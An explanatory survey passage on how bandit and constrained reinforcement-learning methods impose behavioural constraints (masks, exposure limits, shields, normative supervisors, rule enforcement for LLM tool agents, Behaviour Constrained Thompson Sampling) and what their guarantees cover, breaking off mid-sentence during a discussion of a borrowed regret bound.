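# Behavioural constraints in online learning agents: how bandit and sequential decision methods impose them, and what they guarantee

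## Bandits, constraints and the kinds of guarantee

An online learning agent is a program that learns while it acts. It makes a choice, observes a reward, adjusts its estimates and chooses again. It has no separate practice period, so its mistakes have real consequences. Recommender systems, online advertising and adaptive clinical trials all use such agents. A behavioural constraint restricts what the agent may choose, and it can come from law, safety, professional duty or a person's values. It often forbids the choices that earn the most reward. Researchers have found many ways to build constraints into online agents and have proved guarantees for many of them. These guarantees look similar on paper but differ greatly in what they rule out.

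Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) motivate their work in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* with the example of a film recommender for a family account. Parents may not want certain films recommended to their children, however highly the children would rate them. Suppose the recommender proposes one film each evening. The films are its arms, or actions. The word "arm" comes from the slot machine, once known as a one-armed bandit. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, each with its own unknown payout rate, who can learn the rates only by pulling the levers. Any problem of this form is called a multi-armed bandit. If the recommender also observes some features before it chooses, such as who is watching, those features are the context, and the problem is a contextual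 bandit. The reward is the viewer's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy is a rule that gives the film to propose, or the probability of proposing each film, in each context.

### How a bandit agent learns

The recommender receives a rating only for the film it proposed, so it gets no data on how the others would have done that evening. It therefore has to balance exploitation, which means proposing the film with the best record so far, against exploration, which means proposing a film with a thin record to learn more about it. Exploration usually means lower ratings that evening.

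Regret measures how well an agent handles the conflict. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the mean reward of the arm the agent chose in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the mean reward of the arm that some comparator would have chosen. In an ordinary bandit the comparator is simply the best arm. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent loses as much per evening in its tenth year as in its first week. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which comes to 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Any growth slower than $T$, which the literature calls sublinear, drives the average loss towards zero, and in that sense the agent learns. Many bounds take the form $\widetilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

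A greedy agent, which always plays the arm with the best average so far, can fail badly. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms and a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent has played the first arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the third only 5 times with 2 successes. A greedy agent will now play the first arm almost indefinitely, although five trials are too few to rule out the third. Occasionally trying one of the other arms at random helps, but half of those trials go to the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

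Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, spends its trials better. The agent draws a plausible model of the world and acts as if it were true:

1. For each arm, keep a probability distribution over its mean reward, given the results so far.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Play the arm with the highest drawn value.
4. Observe the reward and update that arm's distribution.

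When rewards are 1 or 0, the agent only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. In the case above, it would play the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Each figure is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm is the best one, so the agent no longer wastes trials on the second arm.

The contextual version, which Balakrishnan and colleagues build on, assumes that an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of the context features, $\mu_k^{\top}c(t)$, with unknown weights $\mu_k$ for arm $k$. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat\mu_k$ and a matrix $B_k$ that records the contexts in which it has tried the arm. Each round, it draws weights $\tilde\mu_k$ for each arm from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and covariance $v^2B_k^{-1}$, where $v$ sets the overall spread. It plays the arm with the largest $c(t)^{\top}\tilde\mu_k$, then updates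 that arm's estimate and matrix. The agent explores more in unfamiliar contexts because the sampled rewards $c(t)^{\top}\tilde\mu_k$ vary more there.

Upper confidence bounds reach a similar end without random draws. The best-known version, UCB1, works as follows:

1. Play every arm once.
2. For each arm $i$, compute its average reward so far plus a bonus, $\hat{r}_i+\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where $n_i$ counts how often the agent has played it.
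3. Play the arm with the highest total, observe the reward, and repeat from step 2.

For the same three arms, the totals in the next round are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14. A mean reward cannot exceed 1; the third total is this high only because the agent knows so little about that arm. The agent plays the third arm, and if its average stayed at 0.4, the agent would keep playing it until it had roughly 150 trials. By then its bonus would have shrunk enough for the first arm to have the highest total. This approach is called optimism, which means assuming the best plausible value where the reward is uncertain. For a fixed set of arms, UCB1's expected regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

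Bandit models assume that tonight's choice leaves tomorrow's problem unchanged. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that assumption. In the version used in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which may also depend on the step. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, $H$, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. On the family account, the state might include what the child has watched this week, since a run of frightening films can change what the child will enjoy or tolerate next. A bandit is the special case with a single state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost signals and limits the expected total of each over an episode. Its best policy may have to choose randomly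 between actions, which is never necessary without constraints.

### Why a constraint is not just a lower reward

A rating records what the viewer enjoyed, not what the parents allow, and a twelve-year-old may well give a violent thriller top marks. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat the constraints as independent of the reward. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) give every arm two unknown distributions, one for reward and one for cost, and the agent must keep the cost below a limit $\tau$. Their examples include a recommendation that attracts clicks but makes customers less likely to return, and a drug that relieves a symptom but causes too many side effects.

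Subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward may not lead the agent to the best policy within a cost limit. Suppose the thriller has a mean rating of 0.9 and a cost of 1, a cartoon has a mean rating of 0.6 and a cost of 0, and the parents will accept an average cost of 0.1. The best policy within that limit shows the thriller one evening in ten and gives a mean rating of $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.6=0.63$ per evening. With a penalty $p$ for each unit of cost instead of the limit, the thriller scores $0.9-p$, so the agent always shows it if $p$ is below 0.3 and never shows it if $p$ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3 the films tie, and every mixture of them has the same penalised score, so maximising that score doesn't single out the one-in-ten mixture. The agent also doesn't know this value of $p$ when it starts, because it is the difference between the films' unknown mean ratings.

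Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for constraints over penalties, with neural networks in mind. A penalty coefficient fixes a trade-off between reward and cost, but people who impose a requirement usually have a specific level in mind, and finding the coefficient that produces it takes trial and error. In one of their cases, removing half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a coefficient passes for routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when a stated limit is raised. They accept penalties for soft preferences and grant that a correct coefficient exists in convex problems. Many methods for online agents keep the penalty but adjust its coefficient during learning, raising it when cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when cost is below the limit. A coefficient adjusted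 this way is usually called a multiplier.

Uncertainty is another reason to keep the signals separate. An agent that explores well is optimistic about the rating of an untried film, but to be cautious about its suitability for children, the agent should assume the worst plausible value. Pacchiano and colleagues build their algorithms on this asymmetry. An agent that tracks only one merged score cannot be optimistic about a film's rating and pessimistic about its suitability at the same time.

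### Where constraints come from

Some constraints are written rules. The parents might exclude every film with an adult rating, and also demand that no more than two of any five consecutive films come from the same category. The agent can check each option before acting, so it never has to break the rule to learn it. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study known rules about blocks of consecutive actions, including variety limits for a recommender, and prove that some such rules still make learning impossible. The agent may know two permitted patterns of action but have no permitted way to switch between them. For instance, if each film must match the category of the last one, the agent can never leave the category it chose on the first evening.

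Other constraints are given only as examples. The parents mark some films as fine and others as not, and the agent has to generalise from these. The recommender of Balakrishnan and colleagues learns its constraint this way from a teacher, and gets no further feedback on it once it starts recommending. The risk is that the agent will misjudge films unlike any the parents marked.

In the remaining cases, the agent measures a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as complaints from parents. The measurements are noisy and arrive only after the choice, so the agent may learn that a film was unsuitable only by showing it. To respect the limit from the first round, the agent needs some prior knowledge of what is safe. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) assume that it knows one strategy that stays strictly below the limit. They call assumptions of this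 kind necessary because the agent has no data in the first rounds with which to pick a safe strategy.

### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

If a paper proves that its recommender has low regret and respects the parents' limit, the value of that guarantee depends on the answers to five questions.

Reward and the constraint need separate bounds, because an agent can achieve low regret by breaking the constraint. The best policy within the parents' limit earns 0.63 per evening. An agent that shows the thriller every night earns 0.9, so its regret against that policy is −0.27 per evening, but it breaks the limit every time. An agent that shows only the cartoon never breaks the limit, but it earns 0.03 less per evening than the best policy, so its regret grows linearly. Efroni and colleagues therefore bound lost reward and violations separately. A bound on lost reward alone would not assure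 the parents that the agent keeps to their limit.

A constraint can apply to each round or only to the total over many rounds. "No horror tonight" is a per-round constraint, which many papers call stage-wise. "At most thirty violent films a year" is a long-run constraint, and it permits all thirty in January. Hosseini and colleagues' rules apply to every block of $w$ consecutive actions, so $w=1$ gives a per-round constraint, $w=T$ limits the whole run, and values in between limit shorter periods. In a Markov decision process, a round is usually an episode, and a limit on each episode's total can still allow a very bad single step.

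*Is violation signed or positive?* Write $c_t$ for the cost in round $t$. The two measures are

$$V_{\text{signed}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-\tau),\qquad V_{+}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\;c_t-\tau\}.$$

A cautious round can cancel a bad one in the signed sum, but not in the positive sum. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, gives a short example. If $c_t-\tau$ alternates between −1 and +1, then after an even number of rounds $T$ the signed violation is 0 and the positive violation is $T/2$. As Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, an agent can be unsafe in every second episode and still have no signed violation.

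A bound on positive violation also caps the number of rounds with large violations. If $V_{+}$ is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, then at most 1,000 of those rounds exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. A signed total of 100 gives no such cap. Slow growth in positive violation still allows some violations, and most of them may occur early, when the agent knows least.

Signed violation is sometimes the right measure. With an energy budget backed by a battery, for example, a day of light use can make up for a day of heavy use. For that case Aggarwal prefers an intermediate measure, the largest net overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. It equals 1 in the alternating example, and it prevents an early surplus from hiding a later overspend. Noise is another reason to use a measure weaker than positive violation. Aggarwal proves that when the agent observes constraint values only through noise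 of unknown distribution, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and positive violation grow sublinearly, but the intermediate measure can still be controlled. Terminology varies between papers. Positive violation is also called "strong" or "hard" violation, and CCV means the sum of positive parts in some papers but the positive part of the final total in Aggarwal's.

*Does it concern expected cost or actual cost, and with what probability?* With $\tau=0.1$, the policy that shows the thriller one evening in ten may satisfy or violate the constraint, depending on the constraint's form. In the table, $c(a)$ is the mean cost of film $a$, $C_t$ is the actual cost on evening $t$, and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure.

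| What must stay within the limit | Condition | Does the one-in-ten policy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, averaged over the policy's random choice | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[c(a)]\le\tau$ | Yes |
| Mean cost of the film chosen | $c(a_t)\le\tau$ | Not on thriller evenings |
| Cost that occurs, with high probability | $\Pr(C_t\le\tau)\ge1-\delta$ | Only if $\delta$ is at least 0.1 |
| Cost that occurs, without exception | $\Pr(C_t\le\tau)=1$ | No |

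Pacchiano and colleagues analyse both mean-cost conditions, and offer the looser one because the stricter often makes agents overly conservative. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the cost that actually occurs, in a bandit where the chosen action affects both the average cost and its spread. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the condition without exceptions to the total cost of an episode. Most constrained methods for sequential tasks use expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its limit on average while a small fraction of episodes cost far more, so it measures the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes as well as the overall mean.

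Many theorems also hold only with a stated probability, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee about single outcomes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two. It guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, that every policy the agent executes has an expected cost within the limit. With $\delta=0.025$, this guarantee may fail in up to one learning run in twenty. In the other runs the expected cost stays within the limit, but an individual episode can still exceed it.

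An agent's regret depends on the comparator. The agent that shows only the cartoon gets 0.6 per evening. Its regret is zero against the best single film that respects the limit, which is the cartoon itself. Against the best random mixture within the limit, the comparator that Bollini and colleagues use, its regret is 0.03 per evening, and against the best film regardless of the limit it is 0.3. The same behaviour would count as a success only under the first comparator.

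Contexts and changing rules widen the choice of comparator. Pacchiano and colleagues compare the agent with the best permitted action in each round, which can differ from one viewer to the next. Aggarwal's constraints change from round to round, and the comparator is a single fixed action that satisfies all of them. On the family account, that would be one film acceptable on every evening of the year, including those with a toddler in the room. Such a film may be rather dull, and therefore easy for the agent to match. Hosseini and colleagues use both the best fixed action and the best permitted sequence of actions, and show that for rules with enough symmetry the two differ by an amount that depends on the block length $w$ and not on $T$. Without that symmetry, the best sequence may have to keep changing.

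Regret means something different when the comparator ignores the constraint. The recommender can earn at most 0.63 per evening within the parents' limit, and the thriller earns 0.9, so any agent that obeys the limit has regret of at least $0.27\,T$ against the thriller. This linear regret reflects the ratings lost by following the parents' rule rather than a failure to learn.

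## Enforcing rules that are known in advance

If the parents on the family account can write their rule down and the recommender can check every film against it, the simplest way to enforce the rule is a mask, a filter that removes forbidden films before the learner chooses. Thompson sampling then draws plausible mean ratings only for the films permitted this evening, and otherwise works as before.

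The agent never plays a forbidden arm, so positive violation is exactly zero from the first evening, with no probability of failure, however poor the agent's estimates are. If the permitted set stays the same, the problem is an ordinary bandit with fewer arms, and UCB1 keeps its reward guarantee: its regret against the best permitted film grows only logarithmically. If the set changes, the sensible comparator is the best film permitted on each evening. Researchers also use masked agents as a benchmark for agents that have to learn the rule.

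A mask can only permit or forbid an action, so parents who would accept the thriller one evening in ten cannot use it to set that limit. Removing the film lowers the reward by 0.03 per evening compared with the best policy within their limit, while leaving it in puts no limit on how often it can be chosen.

### Limits on how often

Bandits used for personalisation tend towards extremes. As the agent learns, it puts more and more probability on the best arm, so a news feed can end up with a single kind of article. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, counter this by limiting the probability of each kind. They sort the arms into groups $G_1,\dots,G_g$ and require

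$$\ell_i\le\sum_{a\in G_i}p_t(a)\le u_i\qquad\text{for every group } i \text{ and round } t,$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the probability of showing item $a$, and $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest shares allowed. In their example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 0.75. A Republican reader can still get three times as many Republican articles as Democratic ones, and the agent is free to personalise within each group.

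Their faster algorithm, Constrained-ε-Greedy, works as follows:

1. Keep the average reward of each item so far.
2. Find the permitted distribution $p_t$ with the highest estimated reward. This is a linear program. If the groups don't overlap, the agent can solve it by giving each group its minimum share and then handing out the rest to the best items until they reach their caps.
3. With probability $1-\varepsilon_t$, sample an item from $p_t$. With probability $\varepsilon_t$, sample from a fixed distribution $q$ that lies inside the limits with some room to spare, $\eta$.
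4. Observe the reward and update the average.

Any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted, so the agent stays within the limits even while it explores. The limits apply only to probabilities, so with a cap of 0.75, there is still about a 6% chance that ten articles in a row all come from the same side. A firm limit on counts needs a rule about the sequence itself, like the sliding-window rules of Hosseini and colleagues.

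Expected regret against the best permitted distribution is $O(\log T/(\eta\gamma^2))$, where $\gamma$ is the gap in mean reward between the best and second-best corners of the permitted set. On the family account, these corners are the one-in-ten policy, which earns 0.63, and the cartoon every night, which earns 0.60, so $\gamma$ is only 0.03. The theorem's exploration schedule is $\varepsilon_t=\min\{1,4/(\eta\gamma^2t)\}$. Even with the largest possible $\eta$, 0.05, the agent would explore at random for its first 89,000 evenings. It would also need a lower bound on $\gamma$ beforehand, although $\gamma$ depends on ratings it has yet to learn. In their experiments, Celis and colleagues used $\min\{1,10/t\}$, which decays much faster and which the theorem doesn't cover. The exposure limits hold under either schedule.

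In a simulation with two groups of four items, each item in the less-liked group gave 0.1 less reward. Requiring a share $\ell$ for each group lowered mean reward by about $\ell/10$, the forced share times the difference in reward. The algorithm came very close to the best achievable result within 1,000 rounds. A harder test used reading records from 21 people, with 81 articles in seven categories, and set the reward to zero for categories a reader didn't normally read. Under moderate limits the algorithm clearly beat a random choice within the limits, but under the tightest ones it had little advantage. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) later presented the framework in *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* as a way for users to constrain their own feeds, and tested it on conservative and liberal news and on MovieLens film ratings.

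### Shields: looking ahead

Masks and exposure limits both constrain one round at a time. When actions change later situations, a permitted action can lead to a state in which every option breaks the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that rules out such actions in advance. In the paper's running example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1.

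Suppose the level is 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. Opening it breaks no rule now, so a mask permits it. If the inflow is 2 litres per second and nobody draws water, the level reaches 97 after one second and 99 after two. The agent must then either close the valve too early or let the tank overflow.

To build a shield, the designer needs two things. One is the rule, written in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as $G$ ("always"), $X$ ("at the next step") and $F$ ("eventually"). The ban on closing the valve too early becomes

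$$G\big((\text{closed}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).$$

The other is a coarse model of everything the environment might do. It needs no probabilities, only the range of possible outcomes. A program combines the two into a game, in which the environment picks any outcome the model allows and the agent picks actions. It then works backwards. It starts with all states in which the rule is intact and deletes any state where, for some outcome, no action leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. What is left is the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep the rule for ever. For an almost full tank, in whole litres, the calculation gives:

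| State of the valve | Highest level from which the agent can always keep the rule |
|---|---|
| Open, free to close | 99 |
| Must stay open 1 more second | 97 |
| Must stay open 2 more seconds | 95 |
| Closed, about to open | 93 |

The shield blocks every action that might leave the winning region, so it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It is in effect a mask that a program computes from the rule and the model, and it tracks how long ago the valve last moved. It can list the safe actions before the learner chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

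Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment stays within the model, the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The shield is strict because it treats a rare combination of full inflow and no demand the same as a common one. The shielded task is itself a Markov decision process with fewer actions, so a learner that converges to the best policy in ordinary processes also converges to the best shielded policy, provided it can see the shield's state. The result gives no rate of convergence, so it is less informative about reward than a regret bound would be.

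The experiments tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest* the shield left the score unchanged. Each reported shield took two seconds or less to compute, but the problems were small, and in the grid worlds the model was exact.

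### Supervisors that reason about obligations

Rules written for people have exceptions and rely on definitions. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and someone has to specify that turning right counts as proceeding. A normative supervisor uses a deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, to work out what such rules imply in each situation. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached one to an agent that had already learned Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. The added rule forbids eating ghosts.

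Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions on the board into logical facts, and a theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid. The agent's policy then picks the best of the remaining moves. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil" by scoring each move on the number of norms it satisfies minus the number it violates. This fallback is necessary because the supervisor checks only the next move and does not compute a winning region.

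Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, measured how the filter affects performance on a tiny board with one ghost. Some agents trained on the score alone, while others also received a penalty whenever the theorem prover found a violation. Each agent then played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor active in test games | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
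|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Score and penalty | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Score and penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The second row shows the danger of adding a filter after training. The score collapsed because the policy had never learned to play without eating ghosts. Penalties during training prevented most of that loss but didn't stop the violations. Using both the penalties and the filter won the most games, gave the highest mean score and almost eliminated violations. Pac-Man ate one ghost by accident, running into it just as he swallowed the power pellet.

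In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extend training with penalties to neural networks and a larger maze. Temporal logic has no faithful formula for an obligation and doesn't tolerate conflicting ones, so they use it to describe violations instead. "Do $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$" becomes a penalty attached to $F(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$. Their method can also handle duties that arise only after a breach, such as "show a cartoon, and if you don't, at least show a film with a content warning". Neufeld's earlier method could give the same penalty with or without the warning. But a penalty only discourages violations, so this approach gives up the guarantee of zero violations.

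### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A filter on actions doesn't depend on how the agent chose them, so it also works for agents built on language models, even if those don't learn while they act. These agents call tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund, and many rules concern the sequence of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". While the model is writing a call, a solver checks whether the history plus that call would still satisfy the rules. If not, the system makes the model generate a different call.

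On simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Conformance is 100% by design, because no call that breaks a formal rule goes through. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This result is more informative, though part of the gain may come from the measure, which counts a task as completed only if the agent also complied.

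Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck repeating the same forbidden call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore solves a game, as Alshiekh and colleagues did, to identify both unsafe calls and calls that make progress. For business travel, the manual might require a distance check before any booking and forbid flights under 500 km. If the agent tries to book first, it gets back the rule it broke and a suggestion to check the distance. It also can't end the task with a duty unmet until it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

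They count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate rose from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 34% to 61% on another. The effect varied a lot. On a set of banking tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only three points on retail tasks, well within the margin of error.

Temporal rules can also reduce run time. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) wrote rules such as "never re-test a grammar until the data have changed" for an agent that infers the grammar of query languages. The system rejects any step that breaks a rule and prompts the model again. Run time fell 3.8-fold with no significant loss of precision. However, the rules included a time limit,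 which accounts for an unknown part of the saving. Recall, a second accuracy measure, also fell from 0.56 to 0.18 on one of the three languages.

### When the conditions fail

All these guarantees assume that the designer's model is right, that the agent can detect what the rule refers to, and that the rule can be written down.

If the water tank's inlet actually delivers 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can cause an overflow. Worse, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues treats any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield blocks nothing. An overcautious model makes the shield block too much. If the model allowed for 10 litres per second, the shield would keep the valve shut above 69 litres. If it allowed for 40, opening the valve would never be safe and keeping it shut would eventually empty the tank, so no shield would exist. A mask that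 enforces a rule about single choices needs no such model.

Even a mask depends on correctly detecting which actions break a rule. If a violent film carries the wrong age rating, the recommender shows it and records no violation. In MENTOR, a second language model turns free text into the labels that the rules use, and Anand and colleagues found that open-weight models did this poorly unless fine-tuned for it. Their shield also checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from making forbidden statements in a reply. If the agent can measure the relevant quantity only noisily and after acting, it has to learn a cost limit from data instead.

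If the written rule differs from what its writers meant, the agent will reliably obey the wrong rule. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate the manual into logic and another write test cases for the translation. They note that passing these tests doesn't prove the translation correct, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models for this work. Some rules can't be translated at all. Parents may recognise a film that is too frightening for their seven-year-old but be unable to define "too frightening" in terms a program can check.

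## Learning rules from a teacher's examples

Nicholas Mattei, then a researcher at IBM, told VentureBeat in 2018 that explicit rules are easy to define, but that with vast amounts of online data people can't write down every rule they want a machine to follow. They can still give examples. Parents who can't define "too frightening", for instance, can still identify films that are. With Avinash Balakrishnan, Djallel Bouneffouf and Francesca Rossi, Mattei developed Behaviour Constrained Thompson Sampling, which learns a rule from a teacher's examples and then weighs it against the viewer's ratings. They released it as a preprint in 2018 and presented a revised paper at the AAAI conference in 2019.

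The method suits a parent who answers questions while setting up the account and then leaves the agent to work alone. It is meant to stop the agent from playing certain arms at all, whereas conservative bandits only keep total reward above a threshold.

### Two phases and one weight

The agent keeps two linear models for each arm $k$. One predicts the reward from the context and the other predicts permission, on a scale from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). In the teaching phase, which lasts $N$ rounds, it learns only about permission:

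1. The teacher presents a context $c(t)$, and the agent chooses an arm.
2. The teacher marks the choice as allowed or forbidden.
3. The agent updates its permission estimate $\hat\mu^e_k$ for that arm.

The agent can choose its questions by Thompson sampling, treating permission as the reward, or it can choose arms at random. In the acting phase, which lasts $T$ rounds, the teacher is gone:

1. Observe the context $c(t)$.
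2. For each arm, draw reward weights $\tilde\mu_k$ and permission weights $\tilde\mu^e_k$ from normal distributions around the current estimates.
3. Play the arm with the highest value of
$$\sigma\,c(t)^{\top}\tilde\mu_k+(1-\sigma)\,c(t)^{\top}\tilde\mu^{e}_k .$$
4. Observe the reward and update that arm's reward estimate. Leave the permission estimate as it was.

The designer or the user sets the weight $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0$ the agent follows only the learned rule, and at $\sigma=1$ only the rewards. The model of the rule stays fixed after teaching ends, so if the agent has misjudged a kind of film, it won't correct the mistake later.

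Balakrishnan and colleagues confusingly use $r^e_k(t)$ both for the teacher's mark, which the agent tries to maximise during teaching, and for an indicator that a choice violates the rule, which the agent should minimise while acting. In the team's short demonstration paper, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018), the agent maximises it in both phases. The formula in step 3 only makes sense if the symbol means permission, but the error counts in the experiments only make sense if it means violation. Behavioural error, $E(T)$, is here the number of forbidden choices in the acting phase, so each violation increases it.

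Suppose the agent is choosing between a forbidden film with an estimated reward of 0.9 and a permission of 0.1, and an allowed film with a reward of 0.6 and a permission of 0.9. Ignoring the random draws, the scores are:

| σ | Forbidden film | Allowed film | Agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.825 | Allowed film |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.750 | Allowed film |
| 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.675 | Forbidden film |

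The forbidden film wins once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.73. In general, if the forbidden film leads by $\Delta_r$ in reward and trails by $\Delta_p$ in permission, it wins when

$$\sigma>\frac{\Delta_p}{\Delta_p+\Delta_r}.$$

So a large enough reward can outweigh the learned rule. If the agent is unsure about the rule and estimates permissions of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, the forbidden film already wins once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.4. With a perfect model, which gives exactly 0 to forbidden films and 1 to allowed ones, $\Delta_p$ is 1 and $\Delta_r$ can't exceed 1, so no forbidden film can win while $\sigma$ is below 0.5. Errors below 0.5 therefore come from mistakes in the learned model or from the random draws, while errors above 0.5 can still occur with a perfect model.

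The random draws for permission only add noise in the acting phase, because once the teacher has left, the agent learns nothing about the rule by trying an arm of uncertain permission. Using the average estimate instead would avoid that noise, and using the lowest plausible permission would also make the agent cautious about films unlike any the parents marked.

*Constrained Decision-making And Explanation Of A Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2020), a patent application filed in July 2018, describes an earlier design that switches between the two models instead of blending them. The agent lists every arm's expected value under the reward model and under the rule model, then computes the distance between the two lists. If the distance exceeds $\sigma$, it follows the rule model, and otherwise it follows the reward model. Strong conflict therefore makes this agent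 obey the rules, whereas a strong enough conflict makes the blended version disobey them. However, if there are a hundred arms and the rules forbid only the one with the highest expected reward, that arm hardly changes the distance, so the agent may follow the reward model and choose it.

The application also describes a way to explain each choice. Both models are linear, so each feature's contribution to a score is its value times its weight, and the system can list the largest contributions. A parent could see, for instance, that the agent rejected a film because of its horror label. These explanations are one of the few ways to notice a badly learned rule, since the agent gets no feedback about the rule.

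### What the theorems bound

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two bounds on regret. Both rely on a bound for ordinary contextual Thompson sampling, which simplifies to

$$G(T)=\frac{\gamma\,d^{2}}{z}\;T^{(z+1)/2}\;\ln T\;\ln(1/\gamma),$$

where $d$ is the number of context features, $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of failure and $z$ is a constant between 0 and 1. It grows more slowly than $T$.

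Theorem 1 compares the agent with the best arm for reward, regardless of the rule. With probability $1-\gamma$,

$$R(T)\le\sigma\,G(T)+(1-\sigma)\,c_{\max}\,T\,\lVert\tilde\mu^{*}_{\max}+\mu^{e}_{\min}\rVert_2 ,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest size of a context vector, $\tilde\mu^*$ stands for the true reward weights and $\mu^e$ for the learned permission weights. The second term grows in proportion to $T$. That is no defect in itself, because the comparator ignores the rule: in the example above, an agent with $\sigma=0.5$ gives up 0.3 per evening for ever.

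The plus sign inside the norm conflicts with the researchers' explanation of the theorem, which is that the ordinary bound returns if the rule and the reward-maximising policy are close. That would require a difference, which shrinks to zero when the two sets of weights agree, whereas a sum generally doesn't. The preprint's appendix derives a difference, then replaces it with a looser sum of maximum values. The AAAI version still prints the sum, so the explanation fits an intermediate step of the proof but not the theorem.

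A more serious problem is the proof's definition of regret, which subtracts the chosen arm's blended score, not its reward, from the best available reward. At $\sigma=0.5$ the allowed film has a blended score of 0.75, so the measured loss is 0.15, although the viewer's rating is 0.3 below the best available. The proof also applies $G(T)$ to an agent that the original result doesn't cover. Ordinary Thompson sampling plays the arm with the highest sampled reward and learns from it, while the blended agent often plays a different arm and so collects different data.

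The borrowed bound has problems of its own. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, prove regret of at most

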